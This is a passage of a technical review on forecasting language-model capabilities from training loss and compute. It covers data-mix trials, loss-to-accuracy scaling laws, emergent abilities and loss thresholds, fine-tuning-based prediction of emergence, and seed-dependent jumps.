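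$R^*$ falls as models grow and as fresh data per parameter increases. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would be about 2.1 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.5 for a 7-billion one. Earlier work had treated it as a constant, and a common rule is that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh data. Qin and colleagues conclude that four passes are the right number only for models of around 3 billion parameters near the compute-optimal amount of data. But they had no models that large, and the law's typical error on the repeated runs was 3.5% of the loss, or 0.07 nats at a loss of 2. The law also can't describe a loss that rises with further passes, which happens when a model overfits.

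Developers mostly repeat only their best data. The Olmo 3 team limited repetition to about seven copies. In OLMo 2's trials, using the same math data once, twice and four times gave scores of 63.5, 66.0 and 65.0 on the 200-problem sample, where chance can move a score by about three points.

### What a forecaster must know in advance

A forecaster needs to know the planned data mix in detail, not just its subject. The OLMo 2 team tested two versions of a set of synthetic math problems. The score on the GSM8K sample fell from 28.5 to 25.0 when the solutions were written as annotated code, but rose to 65.5 when they were rewritten as ordinary prose.

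The timing of the switch matters mainly because the learning rate changes during the run. Wang and colleagues found that models which had not yet gone through a full cooldown reached a lower loss on the new data. A trial should therefore start from a checkpoint that has not been cooled down, at the learning rate planned for the switch.

Both Olmo teams ran such trials, which they call microanneals. For Olmo 3, the team usually trained a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of the candidate data and 5 billion of web text while lowering the learning rate, and compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Each run used under 0.2% as many tokens as the main run. For OLMo 2, a trial with 0.6 billion tokens raised the score on the GSM8K sample from 28.5 to 63.5, close to the finished model's 67.5 on the benchmark's other 1,119 problems.

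Trials can also reveal problems that no mixing law covers. When the Olmo 3 team left the special markers of chat transcripts in its instruction data, the model printed them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. But short trials can underestimate slower gains. With 5 billion tokens of synthetic Python code, the HumanEval score rose by 5.0 points, and with 12.5 billion it rose by 13.5. Trials of a single source also don't show how sources interact, so the team also ran full 100-billion-token tests of combined mixes.

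The data mix itself is the hardest thing to know early, because developers often choose it while pretraining is under way. The Olmo 3 team tested five rounds of candidate mixes during pretraining, and the average math score rose from 47.4 in the first round to 57.1 in the last. A forecast made early in such a run has to cover a range of possible mixes, including better ones than the team has found so far.

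## Converting loss into task accuracy

A loss-to-accuracy mapping turns a predicted loss into a predicted test score. To build one, a developer collects the losses and scores of smaller models, older models or checkpoints of the current run, and fits a curve of score against loss. The developer then predicts the current run's final loss and reads the corresponding score off the curve.

The most common curve for converting loss into task accuracy is S-shaped. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this curve assumes that a model's average loss is enough to predict its score on every task, and that scores rise from chance to a ceiling along a logistic curve. The paper instead uses a transformer to predict a range of likely later scores from the losses on individual tokens and the scores so far. Most published forecasts still use a simple curve.

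### An exponential law for average error

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, fitted one curve to the average over many tests:

$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

- $\text{Err}$ is the share of wrong answers, averaged over the tests.
- $L$ is the loss on a fixed set of web text.
- $\epsilon$ is the error that the curve approaches when the loss is very high.
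- $k$ and $\gamma$ are positive fitted constants, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the error responds to the loss.

Suppose a model has to reproduce an answer of $\ell$ tokens exactly, and gives each correct token a probability of $e^{-L}$. It gets the whole answer right with probability $e^{-\ell L}$, so its error is $1 - e^{-\ell L}$. This is the same formula with $\epsilon$ and $k$ equal to 1 and $\gamma$ equal to $\ell$. Real tests mix answers of many lengths and formats, so Gadre and colleagues fit all three constants to data.

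They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public datasets. For each dataset, they fitted the curve to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. That model took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. They predicted its loss with a scaling law first, so the results include the errors of both steps. The average covers 17 tests on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. The table shows how far each prediction was from the actual error rate, as a percentage of that rate:

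| Training data | 17-test average | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 81.96% |

The predicted averages are very close, but the 0.05% error is partly luck. It rose to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, the prediction missed by 3.6%. Predictions for individual tests are much worse, especially for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short description. Fitting the mapping also required models that used about ten times as much compute as those needed to predict the loss alone.

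### Two-step forecasts for single tests

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard grade-school science questions. The team trained small models with up to 10²² floating-point operations and fitted a trend to their loss on the correct answers. It then fitted an S-curve from that loss to accuracy, using both the small models and Meta's older Llama 2 models. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though the largest model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs.

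The Llama 2 models had used more compute than the small ones, so the S-curve required less extrapolation than the loss trend. A developer without an earlier generation of large models doesn't have this advantage. Meta also showed the result for only one test.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried the approach on eight tests, using only small models. Their first step has the form of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, but $L$ is now the "task loss", the bits per byte on the correct answer alone. One HellaSwag question describes a woman trying to bathe a dog, and the model's task loss depends only on how well it predicts the correct ending, "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again". The second step is the S-curve:

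$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E, \qquad \text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

$\text{Acc}$ is the accuracy, $L_0$ is the loss at the middle of the curve and $k$ is its steepness. The constant $b$ is the accuracy at very low loss, usually close to 1. The constant $a$ is negative, and $a + b$ is the accuracy at very high loss, which should be close to chance. All the constants are fitted separately for each test. For MMLU, the results were

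$$L = \frac{38.07}{N^{0.23}} + \frac{100.09}{D^{0.24}} + 0.45, \qquad \text{Acc} = 1.00 - \frac{0.74}{1 + e^{-4.83(L - 0.62)}}$$

so a task loss of 1.0 corresponds to an accuracy of 36%, 0.8 to 48% and 0.6 to 65%.

Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 "ladder" models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They fitted the first step using only the final checkpoint of each run. For the second step, they could also use intermediate checkpoints, about 1,400 points in all, because the checkpoints of different models fell on the same S-curve. They dropped the first 10% of each run and smoothed the rest.

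The targets were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models before mid-training, so the forecasts don't cover the score jumps that came with mid-training's new data mix. For the 7B model, the constants above give a task loss of 0.75 and an accuracy of about 52%. The actual accuracy was about 49%, and the unrounded fit missed it by 0.6 points. Rounding the exponents to two decimals is enough to explain the difference between the two predictions.

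The ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets combined. The errors, in percentage points, were:

| Test | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The largest errors were on ARC-Challenge, the test on which Meta had forecast performance well. Both forecasts were too low, and underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating if the test measures a harmful ability.

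HellaSwag was the hardest test to predict for Gadre and colleagues but one of the easiest for Bhagia and colleagues. The use of task loss explains only part of this difference. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced it with the loss on ordinary web text, the HellaSwag errors rose only to 3.7 and 4.7 points. They also had more models and longer training runs than Gadre and colleagues, and used an S-curve. But web-text loss predicted the two ARC tests much better than task loss did, with errors of at most 2.5 points, and its average error over all eight tests was lower.

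Small tests are harder to forecast because their scores are noisy. At 50% accuracy, the standard error from chance alone is 2.2 points on OpenBookQA's 500 questions and 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,042. Bhagia and colleagues suggest checking for noise in advance by measuring how much the task loss varies over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten tests, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7B model. But this result depends heavily on Winogrande, a pronoun test with by far the largest variation and error. Without it, the correlation in their published figures drops to about 0.33, so low variation in loss is weak evidence that a test will be easy to forecast.

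### Using the run's own checkpoints

In the tests above, the tester computes the model's loss on each possible answer separately and counts the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Bhagia and colleagues also tried the more familiar format, where the model sees all the options and answers A, B, C or D. Their ladder models were too small to do better than chance in this format, so they fitted the S-curve to early checkpoints of the target models instead.

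They left out the period before and during the sudden rise from chance, and used checkpoints up to about halfway through the 7B run and a quarter of the way through the 13B run. Combined with the task loss predicted from the ladder, the curves gave MMLU scores within 0.3 and 0.4 points of the actual ones. When they gave the 7B curve the actual final loss instead of the predicted one, its error was 3.0% of the score, or nearly 2 points, so the small error in the full forecast was partly luck, and the errors of the two steps must have partly cancelled. This is still one of the closest published examples of a mid-run forecast of a test score, but each model needed its own curve, and the method can't start until the model has risen above chance.

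### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues left out the loss altogether. For models trained at a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants for each test, and $Q$ is the accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI had used the same form for GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems. It also gives an S-curve. With an invented $\alpha$ of 0.2, successive tenfold increases in compute could take a four-option test from 33% to 44%, 56%, 68% and 78%.

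The formula has no term for irreducible error, so it predicts that a model with unlimited compute would get every question right. That prediction is too high for tests with ambiguous or mislabelled questions, and Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a maximum accuracy below 100%.

They fitted the law to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ floating-point operations and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and code, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. It ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K. They then compared the law with two-step fits that went through the loss on the correct answer:

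| Method | Average error (points) | Average error (% of score) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 1.5 | 1.96 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 6.67 |
| Two steps, S-curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 6.35 |

The direct law's averages in this comparison match its results on five multiple-choice tests alone: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. So the comparison doesn't seem to cover math or code, where the direct law was less accurate.

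Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's errors to compounding. On ARC-Challenge, for example, Bhagia and colleagues' first step was off by 7.0% on the 7B model's loss and their second step was off by 7.6% on its accuracy, but the combined forecast was off by 16.9%. Errors can also cancel, as on BoolQ, where the steps were off by 11.4% and 4.3% but the combined forecast was off by only 1.8%.

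Yet when Bhagia and colleagues merged their own two steps into one formula, it did worse than the two-step version on four of the eight tests. The merged formula had seven constants to fit to 16 finished models, and it could no longer be fitted to the intermediate checkpoints. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only two constants per test and trained models at 48 compute budgets. They also extrapolated much less far than Bhagia and colleagues, whose targets used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run.

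The one-step method therefore works better when a developer has many finished runs with one recipe, a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and a modest jump in compute. Krajewski and colleagues did extend their law to varying ratios by replacing $A/C^{\alpha}$ with $A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, with an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs. They found that a reliable fit needs a minimum amount of compute, which differs from test to test. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance.

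Forecasting loss first and then converting it into a task score lets a developer update the prediction during a run. If a bug or a better optimizer changes the loss, the developer can put the new loss forecast into the second step and get a new predicted score. A law that predicts the score directly from compute alone gives the same forecast whether the run is going well or badly.

### Why the same loss can give different answers

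Accuracy depends on more than the probability of the correct answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, illustrate this with a question that has four options. If a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4, it may be right or wrong, depending on how the other 0.6 is divided. The third row below adds a model with a higher loss:

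| Correct option | Wrong options | Loss on the correct option (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.92 | Right |
| 0.40 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.92 | Wrong |
| 0.30 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 1.20 | Right |

The third model has a higher loss than the second but gets the question right. As training continues, a model learns which answers are plausible, and this can raise the probability of both the correct option and a plausible wrong one.

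Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's result and its training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the result was the log probability of the correct answer. When they divided that probability by the total for all the options, the share fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the share further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

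They argue that these effects don't average out over a large test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer, so gains and losses need not balance. Bhagia and colleagues' results show that total accuracy can still follow a smooth curve within one family of models. But this curve is an empirical pattern that can't be derived from the loss, and it could change if larger models distribute probability differently among the wrong options.

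One remedy is to include the wrong options in the intermediate measure, which Bhagia and colleagues did by using a cross-entropy over all the options. This reduced the second step's average error from 3.6% to 2.75%, but the complete forecasts got worse, missing by about 5 points on average and by 9.0 and 10.4 points on MMLU. The new measure was harder to extrapolate, and its values covered such a narrow range that small errors in the first step caused large errors in the predicted score. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each question. They leave open whether this would work, since the probability of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the correct one.

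### How often the relationship is regular

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had run. After a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential above, performance closely followed a straight line on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse as loss fell, changed direction, was too noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

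The 61% figure suggests that a developer can't pick a test and assume a simple curve will fit it, but it doesn't mean that 61% of abilities are unpredictable. Many of the models were very small, and some of the tests may have been too hard for them. Lourie and colleagues also count a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, although Bhagia and colleagues fitted an S-curve.

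Small changes of set-up also altered the trends. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that appeared both in Gadre and colleagues' data and in another set of models, and three of them behaved differently:

- On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in the first set but followed a clean trend in the second. The two projects had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.
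- On MMLU, both trends went up, but their shape and noise differed greatly.
- BoolQ showed a trend in the first set and none in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it.

The text used to measure the loss mattered too. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama scored higher than models trained on C4 that had the same loss on web text. When the models were matched by their loss on computer code instead, the C4 models scored higher. This problem arises when the training data differ. Within one training recipe, Krajewski and colleagues found that the loss on several kinds of text predicted accuracy about equally well, probably because all these losses fall together as compute grows.

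Defenders of such forecasts have two main replies. The first is to average over many tests, as Gadre and colleagues did, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging works for comparing training recipes but helps little with safety, where the concern is usually a specific ability. Gadre and colleagues' RedPajama forecast was almost perfect on average but missed HellaSwag's error rate by a quarter.

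The other reply is to choose better metrics. Krajewski and colleagues argue that accuracy is predictable if it is properly rescaled, the data mix is fixed and the models are large enough for the test. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses task-specific measures that a developer can compute at every training step. These measures keep changing smoothly after the overall loss has become a poor guide to ability. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, published a year after the 39% result, Lourie and colleagues agree that carefully chosen metrics remove some, but not all, of the irregularity. They also attribute part of it to poorly tuned small models.

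## Abilities that appear only below a certain loss

On some tests, every model so far and every checkpoint of the current run scores no better than guessing. Forecasters then can't fit a smooth curve from loss to accuracy, because accuracy has not risen. They have to predict whether the score will rise above chance, and at what loss.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models. On a test of short arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models didn't jump until about 10²³.

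A flat score can also mislead people about its cause. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed. It had a similar design and used about five times as much compute as the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models Wei and colleagues considered.

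Size and compute are poor predictors of such jumps, though. On 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion were near chance, a PaLM model with only 62 billion parameters did better than chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and a different architecture may explain this. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on the training recipe.

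### Perplexity predicts behaviour better than size

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) found a better measure in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*. They tested intermediate checkpoints of Meta's OPT models in six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. The tests were 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, with two worked examples in each prompt.

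Models of different sizes generally had similar average accuracy when they had the same perplexity on held-out text. For the same compute, smaller models did better than larger ones, except for the very smallest.

Xia and colleagues also identified six "breakthrough" tasks, on which accuracy had seemed to jump with model size. Accuracy on these tasks rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, or a loss of about 2.08 nats. At about the same point, the two largest models began to separate the right options from the wrong ones. Until then, the perplexity of right and wrong options had fallen together.

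Models of equal perplexity did not match perfectly. Xia and colleagues generated text designed to be more probable under a small model than a large one, and its perplexity moved in opposite directions for models of different sizes during training. Scores on single tasks also fluctuated much more than the average over 74 tasks.

### A threshold at a loss of 2.2

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, ran the most direct test of whether loss determines when an ability appears. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and nearly the same architecture as Meta's LLaMA. The two smaller models saw 3 trillion tokens and the largest 2.5 trillion. Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on six skills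 in each language:

| Skill | English test | Chinese test | Score starts to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | From the start |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | ClozeT | From the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | From the start |
| Resolving pronouns | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | From the start |
| School and professional exams | MMLU | C-Eval | Below a loss of about 2.2 |
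| Math word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | Below a loss of about 2.2 |

On each of the 12 tests, checkpoints from all three model sizes fell on one curve when plotted against training loss. When plotted against compute, they fell on different curves for most tests. On MMLU, all three models stayed at about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, until their loss reached about 2.2. Accuracy then climbed steadily. Scores on the other exam and math tests began to improve at nearly the same loss, even though the tests used different languages and answer formats.

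Du and colleagues then trained 28 smaller models, of 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. Every run had its own complete learning-rate schedule, so the result does not depend on mid-schedule checkpoints. Plotted against loss, these models' scores also fell on common curves. On the exam and math tests, all 28 stayed close to chance, so a developer with only these models would have had no evidence of a threshold.

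Du and colleagues therefore define an emergent ability by loss instead of size. If $L^*$ is the threshold, the score above chance is

$$\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < L^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ rises as the loss falls. This also accounts for jumps with model size. With the amount of data fixed, loss follows $L = L_0 + (N_c/N)^{\alpha}$, so it crosses the threshold at

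$$N = N_c\,(L^* - L_0)^{-1/\alpha}$$

and every model smaller than that looks equally incapable.

Other developers' models provide evidence for the common curve but not for the threshold. Du and colleagues computed the loss of checkpoints from Pythia, an open family of models, and compared it with published scores on six easier tests: SciQ, LAMBADA, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and PIQA. Models of different sizes again fell on one curve for each test. But even the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, so the Pythia results can't show at what loss scores on those tests begin to rise. For LLaMA, Du and colleagues had to read the values off published charts, which covered only question answering and common sense. Most points fell on a common curve, but during the first tenth of its training the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with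 the same loss. Du and colleagues found clear turning points on three BIG-Bench tasks, but with their own models.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to their tokenizer and text, so it can't be compared with the 2.08 nats in Xia and colleagues' results, even though the two numbers are close. Whether thresholds transfer between training recipes is a separate question.

### Whether the metric creates the jump

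A year before Schaeffer's work on wrong answer options, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has five tokens and a model has to get all of them right. By the same reasoning as in Gadre and colleagues' exponential law, a model with a loss of $\ell$ per token succeeds with probability $e^{-5\ell}$, if the tokens are independent. The table shows what happens as the loss repeatedly halves:

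| Loss per token | Each token correct | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386 | 25% | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 0.693 | 50% | 3% | 2.50 |
| 0.347 | 71% | 18% | 1.46 |
| 0.173 | 84% | 42% | 0.80 |
| 0.087 | 92% | 65% | 0.41 |

The share of correct answers seems to rise sharply in the middle of the table, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. The model in the first row would probably score zero on a 100-question test, although its true accuracy is above zero.

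Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether such jumps depend on how ability is measured, using GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. It also disappeared when they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, which showed that even the smallest model was above chance. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, which check whether the output exactly matches the target text or whether the most probable option is the right one. On several multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's performance had jumped, its Brier score improved smoothly.

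Wei and colleagues found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while the scores stayed flat. They considered this an incomplete explanation for sudden jumps in scores, because it did not predict where scores would start to rise and because jumps also occur on tests answered with a single choice.

Du and colleagues tested the metric explanation on MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This probability stayed at chance level until the loss at which accuracy also began to rise. The Brier score improved before that threshold, but it can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On a test with four equally common answers, a model that is always certain of option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better, and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75.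 Neither model's predictions depend on the question, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability. The models in the study reached that only after their loss had fallen below the threshold.

Du and colleagues suspect the same problem in Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth LaMDA curves. They had to assume that the Brier scores in those curves were averaged over the answer options. If so, only the largest model beat guessing on the four tasks shown.

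A forecaster needs to know whether anything measurable changes before the score does. In arithmetic, something does, and the metric explanation is well supported. For MMLU, whether this happens seems to depend on the question format. Bhagia and colleagues' small models scored at chance when they had to answer with a letter, but they predicted MMLU scores well when the test compared the loss on each answer's full text. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, likewise attribute MMLU's jump to models learning the multiple-choice format. But format can't fully explain the threshold at a loss of 2.2, since RACE has a similar format and its scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues think MMLU's questions are harder than RACE's.

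Some abilities also have a minimum requirement that holds under any metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. The number of layers is fixed during a run, so a model with too few would stay at chance however long it trained.

### Why a threshold helps only after someone has found it

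Once a developer knows the threshold, they can use a loss forecast to predict roughly when the ability will appear. The prediction is rough because loss falls slowly late in a run. For example, three curves were fitted earlier to the same two early losses, with floors of 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0. If the threshold is a loss of 2.2, the first curve reaches it after 88% of the planned run, the second just after the planned end, and the third 41% beyond it. All three fit the early losses equally well, but only the first predicts that the finished model will have the ability.

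Before anyone has found the threshold, the run's own scores cannot locate it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, describe a score that leaves chance level with the formula

$$\text{Score}(L) = A\,\max(L^* - L,\ 0) + B$$

where $B$ is the score from guessing and $A$ is the slope after the threshold. As long as $L$ is above $L^*$, the formula gives $B$ whatever the values of $A$ and $L^*$. A flat series of scores is therefore consistent with any threshold below the current loss. It is also consistent with there being no threshold at all, and more checkpoints don't help.

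Scores can also fall before they jump. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on indirect object identification, which tests whether a model can complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, accuracy fell below chance and then recovered, while the loss on ordinary text fell at every checkpoint tested, from 3.73 to 2.80 nats. Extrapolating from the scores during the decline would have wrongly predicted that accuracy would keep falling.

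### Looking for partial progress

When a score is flat, the easiest way to look for progress is to measure something more sensitive, such as the probability of the correct answer or the number of wrong tokens. These measures work best for long answers, where a model can be partly right. A developer can compute the probability of a reference answer at any checkpoint, but this is less informative for tasks with many valid solutions, such as writing a working program. A developer can also add enough questions to measure a success rate of one in a thousand.

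On multiple-choice tests, the probability a model assigns to the correct answer can fail completely as an early sign of an ability. Snell and colleagues found that a measure based on this probability jumped on both MMLU and CommonsenseQA rather than rising gradually. A flat probability therefore doesn't show that the ability is far off.

Another clue is the order in which models learn skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of nine models from four families on 91 simple tasks. Of these, 38 combined other tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and models mostly learned the combined tasks after the component tasks. A developer who sees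 the component skills appear therefore has some reason to expect the combined skill, but can't tell from the order alone when it will appear.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the whole learning curve of a combined task without testing the model on it during training, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. They predicted the score at each step from the scores of similar tasks at that same step, so this isn't a forecast from early checkpoints. They measured similarity from the model's internal activity on prompts it had answered correctly, which requires a model that can already do the task.

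### Bringing the jump forward by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning earlier models can produce a rise in performance that a developer can measure. Snell and colleagues took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA, and fine-tuned each one on examples of a single task. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt. The more examples a model was fine-tuned on, the earlier the jump came. Models of different sizes with the same loss shifted by the same amount, which supports Du and colleagues' common curve.

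The forecast runs this relationship backwards. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the checkpoints on subsets of different sizes and fitted the threshold as a function of the number of examples $n$:

$$L^*(n) = k\,(\log n)^{a} + c$$

Here $k$, $a$ and $c$ are constants fitted together with the slope and base of the score curve. Setting $n$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should start to score above chance. The smallest fine-tuning subsets, often a few hundred examples, mattered most because they are closest to the case without fine-tuning.

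To test the method, they fitted it only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance on all four tests, and compared its predictions with results from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 nats of the actual ones. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method worked. The last column below converts the results to a single run, in which compute grows in proportion to tokens. The conversion assumes that the ability appears at the very end of the run and that the method would predict equally far ahead.

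| Test | Reach in compute | Earliest useful point in a run |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 23% |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 26% |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 43% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 53% |

These results are best cases. On GSM8K, one prediction narrowly failed, although the predictions on either side of it succeeded. The standard for success was also generous, since a prediction could be off by up to 0.1 nats. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, lowering a compute-optimal model's loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 5.5 times as much compute. A prediction could therefore count as correct and still misjudge the required compute by a larger factor than the method can predict ahead, although many of the main predictions were off by much less than 0.1 nats.

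Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a harder case, the programming problems in APPS. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of them, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. The method put the threshold about 0.15 nats below that model's loss. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach it, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger Llama 2 model to check this on.

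Extrapolating to four times the compute is modest compared with the thousandfold extrapolation of GPT-4's programming scores, but OpenAI's method needed small models that already solved some of the problems. During a training run, a fourfold extrapolation could still give weeks of warning, if the developer knows which ability to look for and has examples to train on. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for AI agents, which must combine many skills. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. If the ability is already there, a flat score on the raw checkpoint understates what someone with a copy of the weights could do.

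### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Even a well-measured threshold may not hold for the next run. Zhao and colleagues (not the Tea Leaves team) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, some runs handled the longer numbers well and the rest mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Anyone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

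Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU one study took a finished model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random values. It did this 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU data, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached that level with 10% MMLU data.

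Zhao and colleagues still found the split when they measured the loss on the MMLU answers, so the all-or-nothing metric had not caused it. The training loss instead varied smoothly around a single peak. Runs with similar training loss can therefore differ in whether they have an ability.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same randomness in the timing of jumps within a run. They used Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but at different points in training. Some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct digit stayed very small and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints,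 typically 1,000 steps apart.

The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of 16 attention heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability. The change in attention was therefore a cause of the jump, but it couldn't have been used to predict the jump because the two happened at the same time.

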